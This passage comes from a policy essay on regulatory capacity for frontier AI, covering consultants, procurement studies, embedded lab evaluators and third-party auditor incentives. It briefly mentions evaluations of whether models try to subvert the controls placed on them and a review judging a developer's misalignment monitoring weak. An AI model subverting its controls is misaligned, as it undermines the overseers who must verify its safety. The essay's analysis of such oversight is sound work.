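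One obvious remedy is to ban officials from working for a developer for some time after they leave, but this makes recruitment harder. Suppose an evaluator could earn $300,000 at a developer and $110,000 elsewhere. A one-year ban would cost that person $190,000, or $95,000 for each year of a two-year term in government. That could easily cancel out a technical allowance. An agency could pay people during the ban, or apply it only to officials who decide cases and exempt testers.

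Former employees of developers need a different rule, because their conflict of interest exists from their first day. Agencies usually keep them off cases involving their old company. A large agency can do this easily, but a small one may lose the only person on the case who understands how that company trains its models. A reasonable compromise would be to let the former employee explain the technology and suggest tests, while colleagues with no ties to the company interpret the results and decide how to respond.

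## What happens when agencies rely on consultants and vendors?

An agency that can't hire AI specialists can still pay for their work. Governments routinely do this when they want AI for their own use. In 2023 US senator Gary Peters said that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*). Hiring contractors avoids civil service pay scales and months of recruitment, but someone at the agency still has to decide what to buy and judge whether the result is good.

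A regulator could hire a consultancy to draft its rules, pay a contractor to build and run its model tests, or subscribe to a vendor's software for reading safety reports. In each case most of the learning happens outside the agency.

When consultants draft a rule, the agency doesn't keep the reasoning behind it. If they recommend a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, only they know which other thresholds they considered and why they rejected them. Once developers change how they train models, the agency has to hire someone again. In principle officials write the brief, but if they have no view of their own, they will probably accept the consultants' description of the problem. This is a particular risk where consultants or donors help write a whole national AI strategy. The consulting firm may also advise AI companies on complying with the rules it drafted, and it gets more of that work when the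 rules are complicated.

When an agency hires a contractor to test a model, the contractor's engineers learn which tests break and how much effort it takes to bring out the model's capabilities, while the agency receives a score and a report. The agency controls the work only if someone on its staff can write the specification, and changing the work later can be slow. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) explains that US federal officials can't add work outside the original scope to an existing contract and must make a new purchase instead. If a contractor testing whether a model could help with biological weapons found that it was alarmingly good at breaking into computers, the agency might need a second contract to find out more. A contractor that also wants business from AI developers has a reason not to embarrass them.

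The vendor of a finished product usually decides what it does, when it changes and how much of its workings customers can see. An AI regulator would also face an unusually direct conflict of interest, because the best software for reading a 186-page risk report probably runs on a model from one of the companies that write such reports. The agency would rely on a developer's product to find that developer's mistakes, and would struggle to switch once it had built its procedures around the product.

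### Do consultants weaken the governments that hire them?

In *The Big Con* (2023), the economist Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that a government that hands difficult work to consultants becomes less able to do it next time, because organisations build skill by doing such work. The government also becomes less able to tell whether the consultants did the work well, which gives it more reason to hire them again. They also argue that the large firms earn more than their work is worth by making anxious clients feel confident, and that these firms often advise both governments and the industries that governments regulate. Mazzucato and Collington want governments to rebuild their own teams, make consultancies disclose conflicts of interest and write learning into contracts.

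The book's evidence is mainly case histories, which show how this cycle can work but not how common it is. Governments may also hire consultants because earlier cuts removed their own experts, in which case relying on consultants is a result of weak capacity as well as a possible cause.

An Australian case suggests that an agency may check little of the work it buys from consultants. In July 2025 the country's employment department published a Deloitte review of the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report in October, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The department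 said the recommendations hadn't changed.

The department may well have needed outside help to assess the software, but anyone could have looked up the references. Some of the risk in buying expertise is that officials trust an expensive report too readily, and hiring engineers wouldn't fix that.

In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues followed between 120 and 128 acute hospital trusts, nearly all of those in England, from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on management consultants. The researchers compared each trust's consulting spending with its costs relative to the national average for the same mix of treatments, controlling for factors such as size, teaching status and how busy the trust was.

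Hospital trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Every £100,000 in fees was associated with about £880 in extra costs, or roughly £10,600 a year for an average trust. That is small compared with the fees, which averaged £1.2 million a year per trust, so the main finding is that this spending brought no average gain in efficiency. Patients' ratings of their treatment didn't improve either. The consultancies' British trade body, by contrast, claims that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend.

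According to Discover Society's *The inefficiency of using management consultants in public sector organisations* (2018), among the quarter of hospital trusts that spent the most on consultants, a third became modestly more efficient. The study combines spending on every kind of project, from reorganising a ward to advising on a private finance deal, so it can't identify which projects were worth the money.

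*The management consultancy effect*, a follow-up study summarised in PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, looked at why hospitals kept buying consultancy. Heavy use in the past predicted heavy use later, even without efficiency gains. The biggest users had relatively more managers than other trusts, and they weren't the poorest performers. This fits Mazzucato and Collington's idea of a self-reinforcing habit, although a hospital with a long building project would also hire consultants year after year. The briefing puts the loss of efficiency at 3.5 to 8 percent, depending on the measure. That seems much larger than the earlier estimate, so the true size of the effect is quite uncertain.

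### The case for hiring them anyway

Hospitals in trouble may be more likely to hire consultants, which could explain the link between consultancy spending and inefficiency. Kirkpatrick and colleagues controlled for each trust's earlier efficiency and found that one year's consultancy spending predicted the next year's costs. They found no statistically significant evidence that inefficient trusts went on to spend more on consultants. These results weaken the alternative explanation but don't rule it out. A trust that expected an expensive merger, for example, might hire consultants a year in advance, and its costs would then rise because of the merger rather than the consultants' advice.

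American consultants surveyed for *Management consultants and the United States' public sector* (Momani, 2013) said that governments hired them for knowledge that was unavailable inside the public sector. Consultants have an interest in saying so, and the English hospitals with the most managers used consultants the most, which suggests that those hospitals weren't making up for a lack of managers. But an AI agency with two empty senior posts and a year-long hiring process does lack the knowledge. The consultants in the English study also advised on strategy and organisation, so their record is weak evidence about a biologist who designs a model test.

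Demand for some skills comes in surges. An agency may need three security engineers for a month after a serious incident and none for the rest of the year. Other skills are so narrow that no single agency could keep a specialist busy. Suppose an agency needs a virologist for 12 weeks a year. At invented prices, a full-time employee would cost $240,000 a year, while a contractor charging $10,000 a week would cost $120,000. The employee would be cheaper only if the agency had more than 24 weeks of work a year.

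Several public bodies could instead share a specialist, such as a virologist. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* recommends a similar arrangement, an internal consultancy whose staff move between parts of the health service. It argues that this keeps valuable knowledge inside the service, but accepts that outside consultants are useful in limited circumstances. Sharing staff would work less well during a big incident, when every agency could need the same people at once.

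### What officials couldn't check when they bought AI

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 officials in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities had no capacity to build AI systems of their own. Vendors often refused to show officials a model or its training data, usually citing intellectual property. Some wouldn't say whether they would train future models on the city's data, or how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. The cities also had to sign a contract to get past the vendor's paywall, so they agreed to terms before seeing how the system behaved. Several officials regretted those terms once harms appeared.

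When vendors did answer, officials often couldn't use what they learned. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for a standard measure of how well a model fits its data, but didn't know what a good value would be. In another city, a team bought a chatbot without anyone discussing that it might make things up. Officials with little background in AI learned much of what they knew from sales representatives, who had no reason to mention such problems.

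Much of the AI also bypassed the cities' checks. Some tools were free or too cheap to trigger a formal purchasing review, and vendors added AI features to software that cities already used, so a city that scrutinised every new AI contract would still have missed both.

*Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, describes similar problems in English local government. It draws on a workshop and interviews with 29 people from 19 organisations, including suppliers and regulators. Councils couldn't properly assess suppliers' claims and left so much of the monitoring to them that suppliers could "mark their own homework". Some suppliers got away with exaggerating how many other councils used their products because councils rarely shared information with each other. Councils that handed over data to help build a system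 sometimes risked having to pay later for what the supplier learned from it.

Existing guidance didn't help much. The institute's earlier review of 16 guidance documents and laws found more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit, and no standard way to weigh them against cost. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* says council staff still need more support to question AI companies and to write contract clauses that let councils track a product's effects.

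A few American officials did much better. When a vendor gave one city no way to assess its gunshot detection system, an official and her colleagues developed their own measures and monitored the system themselves. An IT director elsewhere asked a vendor for basic performance figures, was told they were "proprietary", and cancelled the purchase. She could do this because the city's AI review was compulsory. In other cities, reviewers had no say over the final decision, and purchases went ahead after vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

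Neither study measures how common these problems are. Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, mostly in large cities, which probably have more expertise than small ones. Both studies also rely on what people chose to tell researchers, and the American one had some funding from PwC, a large consultancy.

More importantly, a city that buys AI is a customer and can't force vendors to comply with its requests. Vendors' refusals to cities are therefore weak evidence of how developers will treat a regulator that can fine them. They are more relevant to testing institutes, which also can't compel cooperation. However, a regulator has to deal with whatever companies release and can't decline a bad product as a customer can.

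The difficulty of interpreting answers carries over to regulation much better. An official who doesn't know what error rate is acceptable in a chatbot won't know what score is acceptable in a frontier model's safety report either, and a legal power to demand the score doesn't help. If anything, the regulator is worse off, because a city can eventually ask its own residents and staff whether a tool works.

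### Do better buyers get better results?

The effect of a good buyer is easiest to measure for ordinary goods. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. They used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow categories and compare prices for nearly identical items. Many procurement officers bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officers, so the researchers could see how prices changed when an organisation switched officers.

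Buyers accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices. About half of this came from the individual officer and half from the organisation that wanted the goods, such as a school or ministry. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, the state would have saved around 12 percent of its spending, or $10 billion a year. Good buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders.

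That is a large effect, but it applies to purchases where everyone agrees on what the item is. The study can't show how much the buyer matters when two offers to test a model have the same title but are otherwise completely different. Research on buying services is more useful for that question.

Decarolis and colleagues examined 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction work between 2010 and 2015. They measured the competence of 96 government bureaus using a survey in which employees rated the quality of their own unit's work. Simply comparing these ratings with contract outcomes would be misleading, because the most competent agencies take on the hardest projects. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings but worse delays and cost overruns than the Justice Department, which had the lowest.

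To get round this, the researchers used the deaths of employees, particularly well-paid ones under 50. Such deaths are rare and disrupt a bureau's work, but they are mostly unrelated to how difficult its contracts are, so the researchers could use them to estimate how a loss of competence affects contracts. They found that a one standard deviation rise in competence cut delays by 23 percent and cost overruns by 29 percent, and halved the number of renegotiations. Bringing every bureau up to the level of the top tenth would have saved about $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

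These figures depend heavily on the method. When the analysis leaves out the deaths, the estimated effect on costs is only about a seventh as large. The method also assumes that a death affects contracts only by lowering the bureau's competence, as rated by its own employees. But if the person who died was managing a difficult contract, that contract could suffer even if the office was otherwise as competent as before.

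Still, some of the detailed results are relevant to AI. Competence mattered more for complex contracts and for those that gave officials more discretion. Deaths did more damage before a contract was awarded, when officials were designing the tender, than while the work was under way. An agency that plans to hire an expert to supervise a contract should therefore probably do so before it writes the specification.

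Cooperation within an office also seemed to matter more than its skills. Offices whose staff said they worked well together did better on cost and time, while the ability to recruit skilled people was linked to slightly fewer delays and was not linked to costs. These findings are only correlations, but some data specialists in Machirori and Studman's interviews said that colleagues consulted them too late or not at all. An AI agency could easily waste an excellent engineer in the same way.

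Closer supervision of contractors doesn't always improve results. Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) quotes a study of 262,857 US federal projects, in which officials had to actively monitor contractors on projects with budgets above a certain cutoff. The monitoring increased delays by 6 to 14 percent and cost overruns by about 1.5 percent. Checking takes time, and these figures don't measure whether it caught bad work, which an AI regulator would care about most. But the result is a good reason not to judge an agency's competence by how many progress reports it demands.

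### How much skill an agency has to keep

The studies of buyers support a middle position between doing everything in-house and buying everything, in which the public body is an informed buyer. An informed buyer has enough skill to specify, supervise and reject outside work, but doesn't need to be able to do all of it. For example, a city official can monitor a gunshot detector without being able to build one.

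When an agency hires a contractor to test a frontier model, officials have to specify which dangerous abilities to look for, how much computing power to allow and what would count as a worrying result. They have to supervise the work by reading some of the model's transcripts while the tests are running, when they can still ask for changes. Before accepting the results, they should rerun a sample, and they need the authority to refuse payment if the sample doesn't match. These tasks require people who have run tests themselves fairly recently.

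For a rough estimate, suppose the hypothetical agency from the earlier staffing calculation pays contractors to run its ten evaluations a year instead of running them itself.

| Agency's own time on each evaluation | Person-weeks a year, all tasks | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks (runs it in-house) | 600 | 15 |
| 20 weeks (supervises closely, repeats much of the work) | 400 | 10 |
| 8 weeks (specifies, supervises, reruns a sample) | 280 | 7 |
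| None (accepts the contractor's report) | 200 | 5 |

Buying the tests could halve the agency's staff, but the last two posts it might cut are the ones it needs to buy the tests safely. Seven staff are also likely to be too few in practice, because the agency needs two people who can judge each subject it tests for, in case one leaves.

No study has established that eight weeks, or any other period, is enough. The research on Russian and American purchasing shows that better buyers get better results, but it doesn't identify a minimum level of skill below which buying becomes dangerous. The hospital research gives weaker support for the link between skill and results. *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (Policy & Politics, 2018) partly blames politicians and managers who buy badly and then ignore even good advice. It also cites research showing that the value of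 consultants to bodies that commission health services depended heavily on whether the client took part and learned from them.

An agency can use the contract to require consultants to share some of that learning. Sturdy, one of the hospital researchers, notes that public auditors have repeatedly urged governments to insist that consultants in new specialisms pass on what they know. A regulator could require contractors to work alongside its staff and to hand over their test code, transcripts and failed attempts, which it would need anyway to defend a finding in court. But consultancies have little reason to teach a client to manage without them, and *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi, 2025) points to sales-driven incentives and commercial secrecy as persistent obstacles.

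Some work is unsuitable for outsourcing, regardless of skill. A contractor can estimate how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but whether to accept that risk or withdraw the model is a public decision that officials must be able to explain. They can't do that if the only person who understands the evidence works outside the agency.

Even an informed buyer needs more than one possible supplier. Machirori and Studman found that a few large companies held most of the power in the market for local government AI, which left councils with little leverage. An AI agency that can recognise bad testing will still have to accept it if only one firm bids for the work. If that firm earns most of its income from developers, the agency may not get good testing however much it pays.

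## Can independent evaluators and auditors supply the missing skill?

Independent evaluators can supply much of the missing skill. In 2026 a few of them examined leading AI developers more closely than most governments have. But they have no authority over those developers, and someone in government still has to notice when an evaluator does a poor job.

Under the general proposal, private specialists test models or audit developers, and the state supervises the specialists. This can go much further than hiring contractors, because the specialists may never work for the agency. A developer might pay them or voluntarily give them access, and officials might see only what the specialists publish.

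### From testing contracts to licensed regulators

The European Commission keeps the specialists closest to the agency. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered types of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider social harms. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. If a specialist costs €200,000 a year, the money would buy about 45 person-years, or an average of seven or eight per lot. That would help a safety unit of 38 people a good deal, provided the unit is an informed buyer.

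Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so nobody knows yet how thorough they will be.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made the more radical proposal that governments license competing private regulators and require every company in the market to buy its regulation from one of them. The private regulators could write requirements, monitor their clients and invent new tools for doing so. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.

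Dean Ball drew on that paper for *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but made joining voluntary for developers. A public commission would license several private bodies, which would certify developers and audit them once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored breaches, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients, even the careful ones, would lose their protection. Ball wants this threat to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

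Revoking a certifier's licence may be too drastic a threat to carry out. If two of the largest developers shared a certifier, revocation would immediately expose both developers to lawsuits, and a commission that wasn't sure of its evidence would probably delay. The commission would also need technical skill from the start, since its main job would be to judge whether applicants for a licence can do the work.

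### Why private bodies might do it better

Private evaluators don't have to hire like a civil service. METR's salaries are much closer to those at AI companies than any government's in the earlier comparison, and a nonprofit can hire without multiple-choice tests or nationality requirements.

They can also specialise. Ball imagines separate bodies for open-weight models, robotics or start-ups that sell agents, and argues that a body built for one purpose would face a smaller information gap than a traditional agency does. Competition should encourage them to try new methods, including using AI to write tests and monitor developers. They can work across borders more easily than governments can.

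An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Few governments could have obtained this access just by asking for it.

Private bodies have a hiring problem too. Ball expects that some of their experts would have to come from frontier developers and might still have a financial stake in them. The suggested remedies are to make staff sell their shares, keep recent industry employees off the board, and cap the proportion of staff with an industry background. A strict cap would exclude some of the expertise that justified using private bodies.

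### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have moved faster than legislators on outside evaluation. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures,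 and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by introducing four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

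| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Embedded staff for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can cut | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
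| What the evaluator can say about cuts | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms contain some awkward restrictions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models regulators know least about, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

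Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they don't meet Altman's pledge. A larger Transluce assessment may follow in early 2027, so OpenAI may still widen the access.

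### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best test so far of what skilled outsiders can find out. In its May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 16 staff, an error affecting about 6 percent of the sample. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had relied on the evidence in the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

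The October review covered a harder subject, the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited ability to do great harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

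The reviewers reached these conclusions from Anthropic's internal version of the report alone, in a review they describe as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version persuaded them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. So experts can find serious weaknesses in a safety argument without using the model, if they have the full document. But the reviewers couldn't measure the risk themselves, and they had to rely on the examples Anthropic chose to include.

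Anthropic had the right to veto that review, which METR staff began under older terms. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of the company, but an auditor shouldn't need the audited firm's permission to criticise it.

METR learned more from a longer stay, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, working out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or some 27 person-weeks. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October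 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Even then, METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could cut any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October for its embedded evaluators. It cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help competitors. METR was free to say so and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

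The stay also let METR question a judgement that matters to regulators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could only publish this finding, whereas a public agency could have ordered the company to respond to it.

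The UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full acceleration report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the cuts make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's decision therefore leaves METR, a private nonprofit, knowing more about a possible national risk than Parliament does. A power to demand documents, like the European Commission's, would be useful to Parliament here.

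Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to the company's staff, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. It is hard to believe that these friendships have silenced METR, given the criticism it has published, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study. The objection about access is stronger, because Anthropic could withdraw access from even a better-behaved evaluator unless a law or a binding contract prevented it.

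### When firms choose their own auditors

In Gujarat, where extra random inspections did little to reduce pollution, researchers got much more encouraging results by changing the rules for private auditors. The state already required many plants to have outside firms audit their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

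*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

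Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine airborne dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

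The auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Some worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so better training would not have addressed the problem. The experiment introduced all the reforms at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also relied on a regulator that could punish plants once it had accurate figures.

Private regulation of AI could easily recreate the old Gujarat system. In the scheme Hadfield and Clark propose, companies choose a regulator by comparing "the cost and efficiency of the services provided", and a lenient one will often look cheap and efficient. Licensing the regulators limits the damage only if the government can detect leniency. Checking an AI audit is harder than repeating a dust measurement, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried.

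### Boeing's engineers and a French implant maker

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself and deal with them directly. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed its own unit for the work. By the time of the 737 MAX, that unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

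The FAA delegated more of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. That year Boeing also changed MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in two crashes that killed 346 people, making it more powerful and extending it to low speeds. The FAA misjudged MCAS partly because key officials didn't understand how much it had changed.

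The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by aviation experts from ten authorities, considered even a high level of delegation safe if the FAA stayed properly involved. But FAA officials knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's planned checks were adequate, and the review called for enough experienced specialists in the oversight office. Boeing's engineers had the technical skill, but they worked for a company in a hurry. In a 2016 company survey, cited in the House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX (2020), 39 percent of respondents reported potential undue pressure. Congress has since required the FAA to approve each member of the company units that do this delegated work.

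AI evaluators who work inside a developer's laboratory but answer to their own organisation are better placed to judge independently than Boeing's engineers, because the developer doesn't control their careers. They may still hope to join the developer one day, though. OpenAI evidently recognises this problem, since its protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Separation from the manufacturer isn't enough either. In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies check medical devices before they go on sale. Governments authorise these certifiers, but manufacturers choose and pay them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, and visited the company regularly for more than a decade. The company knew when the visits were coming and hid the cheap industrial silicone it was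 using. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had the implants.

The US FDA had found problems much earlier. It sent its own inspector to the factory in 2000, then issued a warning letter about how the company made its saline implants. Because those were a different product, the letter doesn't prove that the FDA would have found the silicone. But the inspector was independent of the manufacturer and recorded the problems.

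Victims struggled to hold the certifier responsible. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. Newer EU rules require surprise audits at least once every five years. The AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some high-risk systems, including AI in certain medical devices, so any weakness in this arrangement will also affect AI regulation.

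### What would keep the auditors honest

The deterrence formula for developers also applies to their auditors. Suppose an auditor would gain €2 million in future business by going easy on a developer, but losing its own licence would cost it €15 million. Suppose also that the agency repeats one audit in five. The auditor's expected loss is 0.2 × *c* × €15 million, where *c* is the chance that a repeat audit exposes the leniency. If the agency assigns auditors at random and pays them itself, pleasing the developer is worth less, perhaps €0.5 million in later consulting work.

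| Who chooses the auditor | Agency's skill (*c*) | Gain from leniency (€m) | Expected loss (€m) | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low (0.3) | 2 | 0.9 | Leniency |
| Developer | High (0.8) | 2 | 2.4 | Honesty |
| Agency, at random | Low (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.9 | Honesty |
| Agency, at random | None (0) | 0.5 | 0 | Leniency |

With these invented figures, an agency needs much less skill when developers don't choose their own auditors, though it still needs some. A government short of specialists should therefore probably start by changing who picks and pays the auditors. Developers can still fund the audits through a levy, as drug companies help to fund the FDA.

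Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and frontier AI has few. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only three organisations can do an audit and one has a conflict of interest, only two remain, and a developer can build relationships with both. The agency could at least choose the auditor itself and change auditors every few years.

An auditor that faces no penalty for negligence has little reason to be careful, but a small nonprofit could not pay the damages from a disaster and might refuse the work if it could be held liable for them. Revoking its licence for negligence would be a more realistic penalty. Careless certification would do extra damage under Ball's framework, because people harmed by a customer's misuse would usually have lost their right to sue the developer as well.

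The agency also needs the auditor's evidence. A company can currently show evaluators its most sensitive material but withhold it from a parliamentary committee. An audit law could require evaluators to give the regulator an unredacted copy of their evidence, with penalties for leaking it. Developers would share less willingly, but that would matter less if they had a legal duty to cooperate.

Finally, government staff have to recheck the auditors' work. Suppose the hypothetical agency from the earlier staffing calculation left all ten evaluations to private auditors and repeated two of them from scratch. At 40 person-weeks each, the repeats would take 80 person-weeks. Reading safety reports and investigating incidents would take another 200, so the agency would need seven full-time staff, as many as if it had hired contractors and rerun a sample of their work. Those staff would have to be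 skilled enough to catch a professional evaluator's mistakes, and private auditors would be trying to hire the same people, probably at METR's salaries.

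## How do governments in the Global South oversee AI with few specialists?

Governments in the Global South mostly oversee AI through agencies they created for another purpose, usually data protection. In the best-documented case, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, six days after the company's new policy took effect. The authority had 141 staff that year. In most other countries, AI strategies have spread much faster than bodies that can enforce rules.

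"Global South" is a very broad term for developing economies. One UN-based classification groups Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China with Benin and Bolivia. Most of these governments use AI built by foreign companies. They can't pay the salaries that METR does, and very few have a frontier developer within their borders.

### What the rankings measure

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) of the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores 195 countries on 69 indicators. It measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, rather than whether it can regulate a company. The six groups of indicators include policy capacity, which covers a country's vision for AI, the resources behind it and its international cooperation. They also include governance, which covers the principles a government promotes, its own practices and the environment for compliance.

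| Country | Overall rank | Policy capacity (of 100) | Governance (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| Brazil | 22 | 88.0 | 78.2 |
| India | 27 | 96.0 | 64.0 |
| Chile | 50 | 92.5 | 53.5 |
| Kenya | 68 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 73.0 | 78.8 |

Chile ties with the United States and China on policy capacity, and Rwanda scores slightly higher than Singapore on governance. Rwanda's higher score doesn't mean it could examine a frontier model better than Singapore could, because a government can score well by publishing principles and plans before it has carried out any investigations.

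*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what governments do. Researchers in 135 countries looked for public evidence, up to September 2025, that governments had acted on their AI laws, strategies and guidelines. They found such evidence in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South. This is still a generous test, because a training course counts as action. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation.

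Most of the Global South's rules for AI are also voluntary. Adams and colleagues classed 78 percent as non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. Of the 76 cases they counted in which a protection had become enforceable since their previous edition, only nine were in the Global South. However, EU law accounts for 51 of the other 67, because it applied to all 21 member states in the index at once. Without those 51, the Global North would have 16 cases to the Global South's nine. The gap therefore comes much more from EU law than from rich countries each regulating AI on their own.

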